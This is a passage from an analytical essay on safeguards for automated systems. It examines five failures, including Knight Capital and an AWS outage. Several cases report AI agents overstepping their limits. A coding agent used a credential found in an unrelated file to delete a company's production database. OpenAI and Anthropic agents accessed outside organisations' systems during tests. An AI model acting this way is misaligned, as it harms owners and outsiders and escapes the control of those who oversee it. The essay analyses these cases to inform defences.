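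Littlewood and colleagues show that assuming the agent is only as reliable as the script can give an optimistic answer once test results come in, even if everyone is certain that the agent is better. Suppose the script was equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 50%. Twenty clean runs would practically rule out 50%, leaving an expected rate of 0.1%. Now suppose the agent is better because its bad possibility is only 5%. Twenty clean runs are quite likely at that rate, so the expected rate after them is about 1.4%.

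A system's record counts for less in new conditions, even if the system hasn't changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car tested in winter and then used in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter driving scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer.

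That exchange rate would be too generous for the retailer's agents. Moving an agent from test servers to production is more like taking a car from summer driving to winter driving. Replacing a script with an agent changes the system as well as its operating conditions, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work.

The retailer should therefore use the script's record to choose test cases and judge the results, but not count the script's successes towards the agent's promotion. It can make an exception if the agent only decides whose account to unlock and then runs the old script. The script's record still shows how reliably the script unlocks accounts, but the agent needs its own record of choosing the right person.

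## What past failures show about the three approaches

The retailer's mishaps are invented, but regulators, companies and customers have described five real failures in enough detail to show what the software did unsupervised and how soon its owners noticed. We can only infer whether an inventory, a limit or a supervised trial would have prevented the harm in each case, because nobody can rerun the events with different safeguards.

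The answer also depends on whether a baseline lists the systems an organisation runs, the actions each one performs or could perform, the resources each one can reach, or the interactions between systems. An organisation can have a complete list of its systems and know very little about the other three.

### Knight Capital's unused code

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its automated order router made trades that nobody had requested, and the company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

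The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

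In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a trading programme about to start at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers that ran Knight's order router, and nobody checked the work. When the first orders for the programme arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

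Knight had a chance to notice the problem before trading began. Starting at 8.01, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff didn't usually read messages of that kind. Senior employees saw unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't tell where the shares were coming from. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

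A list of systems would not have prevented Knight's losses, because Knight already knew about its router. A baseline compiled from logs would probably have omitted Power Peg, which had been idle for nine years. Knight needed a list of every action that the code on each server could still perform. The SEC suggests that a simpler step, having a second person check the installation, could have caught the missed server and averted the losses.

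In 2011, shortly before a new market access rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff compiled an inventory of the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Their written description of Knight's systems also left out a trading desk until July 2012, even though that desk had made erroneous trades in the months before.

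An enforced limit would probably have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up evenly over 45 minutes, the account would have passed $2 million within a second, and a $100 million cut-off would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. The loss would then have been roughly $7 million, if losses were proportional to the positions. But the account also held positions from other sources, so a strict cut-off might sometimes have halted legitimate trading.

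Knight had introduced the new code a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme started only on 1 August, so this rollout presumably included none of the orders that triggered the fault. A trial that sent one such order through every server would have found the fault, while a trial on a single server picked at random would have had a seven in eight chance of missing it.

Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

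### The AWS outage of October 2025

At 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, computers could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two programs that AWS had designed to work together.

Computers find an online service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the service's network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for where to send DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that one can carry on if another fails. That night, they interfered with each other:

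1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. In the meantime, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because of its age, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

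The automation couldn't repair the result. Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2.25 am, but by then other automated systems were failing. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had so much work waiting that its tasks expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for that situation. Later, automatic health checks kept removing working equipment from service and putting it back, because the network settings for newly started servers hadn't arrived yet. Some customers of a data-warehouse service had to wait until 4.05 am on 21 October for it to recover.

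A list of automations would have included the Planner and the Enactor without revealing a problem. A list of actions wouldn't have helped much either, since checking, replacing and deleting plans were all normal. AWS needed to know how the Enactors could affect each other when one of them was slow. Measurements might have given a clue if they had included the longest time an Enactor took to apply a plan, and someone had compared it with how soon the clean-up routine might delete that plan. The typical time would have looked safe and wouldn't have exposed the problem.

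The programs' normal operation was in effect a long trial, but AWS calls the interaction unlikely. If the wrong timing came up once in a million updates, 300 updates would have had a 0.03% chance of including it. A test that deliberately delayed one Enactor would have been much more likely to produce it, but an engineer would first have had to think of that test.

Restricting the Enactors' access would not have helped, because their job was to change and delete plans. A limit on outcomes, such as a rule that no program may delete the plan in use or leave DynamoDB without an address, might have worked. AWS relied on limits afterwards. It switched off both programs worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to cap how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers, can remove when health checks fail.

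### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it ran into a credential problem. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database.

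The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. Railway, which hosted the database, accepted the deletion request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to destroy the backups stored with the database. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

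Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But the next morning, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

Abdelwahab's article for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer eventually got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reported the recovery. The lasting harm was therefore smaller than Crane feared when he wrote his account, although his customers had already lost a working Saturday.

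Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process didn't make clear which one to choose and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Either way, Crane had no list of the resources his agent could reach. A useful list would have included credentials in any file the agent could read, even if nobody had given them to the agent. Compiling it would have required more than checking the permissions of the agent's own account.

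If the token had been limited to changing web addresses, as the principle of least privilege requires, the deletion would have failed. A holding period would have made the deletion reversible. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since given both the same delay. This fits Mohanty's view that the incident was a failure of enforcement.

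Railway's staff knew about the difference before PocketOS lost its data. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days earlier. An employee replied that deletions requested by software were immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the website.

A supervised trial is less likely to have helped. The agent could have built up a long, clean record on routine tasks before it met a credential problem. A person approving each command would have seen a deletion request that identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, with no mention of production. Few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused even a plainly dangerous command, and this one would have been harder to recognise as dangerous. Crane's written rules against destructive commands also didn't stop the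 agent.

### Breaches that developers discovered late

The two remaining cases happened inside AI companies, during tests of their own models. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending obtained non-public files from a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the access was unauthorised and apologises for how it responded.

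Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent gained access on 18 June, US time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 55 days later. Another 29 days passed before the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff saw it the next day.

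Nobody at the agency had noticed the breach either. In *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, Jose and Thomas (2026) report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. The portal held combined figures on healthcare use, not individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records. No one has published a financial cost, but the breach led to a government task force and questions at a parliamentary inquiry.

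OpenAI found the incident only because it had begun reviewing past training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a US technology company, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. At one second per run, a person would need almost 32 years to check a billion runs. OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct what the agent had done, but nobody had picked out this action for 55 days.

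OpenAI therefore needed a list of its agents' actions, especially what they had done to systems outside the company. Software could have compiled this list each day and passed the unusual entries to a person. This would not have prevented the first breach, but it might have revealed it within days. OpenAI has since promised extra monitoring during training and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

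Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches took place in misconfigured tests dating back to April. The announcement therefore came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, though Anthropic may have known about the breaches for some time before announcing them. Jose and Thomas report that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

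A list of systems would not have helped either company, since both had started the agents themselves. Limits would probably have worked, because an agent without a connection to outside systems can't break into them. An agent researching public spending needs some access to public information, but OpenAI could have given it saved copies of public web pages, though this would have made the test less realistic. Limits can also be faulty. The word "misconfigured" suggests that Anthropic intended to contain its models during its tests but that the containment didn't work properly. Checking beforehand what the models could actually reach in each test might have exposed the mistake.

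Both breaches happened during trials, which is a problem for the approach of extending authority by supervised trial. RapDev's promotion cycle starts with a person carrying out each action, and a company can't staff that for billions of runs. A trial in which nobody approves each action is safe only if the agent can't harm outsiders, so the company has to set the agent's limits before the trial begins. It also has to check what the agent did, not only whether it completed the task.

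### What each organisation needed to know

The table's verdicts on the three approaches are all inferences. In the table, "inventory" means a list of systems and the actions their owners expected them to take.

| Case | Time to discovery | Known cost | Would an inventory have stopped it? | A limit? | A supervised trial? | What the baseline needed to list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Symptoms at once; 45 minutes to stop | More than $460 million | Unlikely | Probably | Only if it covered all eight servers | Actions, including dormant ones |
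| AWS | 50 minutes to find the source | More than 14 hours of disruption | No | Possibly, if someone had foreseen the outcome | Unlikely | Interactions |
| PocketOS | 10 minutes at most | A weekend without three months of bookings | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely | Reachable resources |
| OpenAI | Up to 55 days | A government task force and an inquiry; no money figure | No | Probably | It happened in a test | Actions already taken |
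| Anthropic | Disclosed after three to four months | Three organisations breached; no money figure | No | Probably, if it had worked | It happened in a test | Reachable resources |

In all five cases, the owners knew the software existed but not what it could still do, what it could reach, how its parts might interfere with each other, or what it had already done. A register of systems alone would not give an organisation the information that mattered in these failures.

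The missing lists would have taken very different amounts of work to compile. The retailer could search the machines where its agents run for stored credentials and test what each one allows, which might take a few days. Listing every action that old code could perform means reading the code. Interactions are the hardest to list because there are so many possible pairs of systems. The AWS case was harder still, because the interaction was between copies of a single program and appeared only when one copy was slow.

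The time taken to discover a failure also varied with who was harmed. Knight, AWS and PocketOS noticed trouble within minutes because they or their customers were losing money or service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models affected other organisations, which didn't complain because some or all of them hadn't noticed. The retailer's restarts and group changes followed the same pattern. An organisation that waits for complaints will therefore be slowest to learn about the harm it does to outsiders.

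### Why failures can't show how often an approach works

These failures became public for unusual reasons. Knight's losses led to a regulator's investigation, AWS's customers couldn't miss the outage, and Crane chose to publish his story. A forgotten script that quietly damages a company's records may never be reported publicly, and its owners may never connect it with the damage. So the fact that none of the five cases involved an unknown system is weak evidence that unknown systems are safe.

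Successes are even harder to see. When a limit blocks a dangerous command, the only trace may be one line in a log. If a limit stops 99 out of 100 harmful actions and the hundredth makes the news, someone who reads only about failures will learn only that the limit failed. It is similarly hard to see the successes of an inventory that led an engineer to switch off a bad script, or a trial that ended with the company rejecting an agent.

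Even if all the failed organisations lacked a complete inventory, that would be weak evidence that inventories prevent failures. IBM reported that 18% of organisations had a complete inventory of their AI agents. If the same share had one for all their automation, and inventories had no effect on failure, there would still be a 37% chance that five failed organisations picked at random all lacked one (0.82⁵).

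Limits look especially good in hindsight, because once an investigator has explained a failure, anyone can describe a rule that would have prevented it. The useful test is whether the organisation had reason to write the rule beforehand. Knight did, because the SEC's rule already required it to block orders that would exceed its capital thresholds. Railway did too, since its website already delayed deletions. AWS had less reason, because someone would have had to imagine an Enactor deleting the plan in use. Accounts of failures also leave out the problems a limit would have caused when nothing was going wrong, such as a strict cut-off blocking legitimate trades.

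The accounts come from parties with something at stake. AWS and OpenAI were describing their own mistakes, while Crane and Railway each had reasons to emphasise the other's. Crane also published a statement in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but the agent wrote it afterwards, in reply to his question, so it is weaker evidence of why the deletion happened than the record of the request.

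A company can draw too narrow a lesson from a single incident. In October 2011, a trading desk at Knight mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted the hours of the system involved, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only the problem that had occurred and not asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders, as its router did in August 2012.

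To estimate how often an approach works, researchers would need to follow a group of organisations chosen before anything went wrong, including those where nothing ever does, and record how each extended its software's authority, how much the software did, and what harm resulted. The retailer could contribute by logging every action its limits block and checking a random sample to see how many would have done damage and how many were legitimate work.
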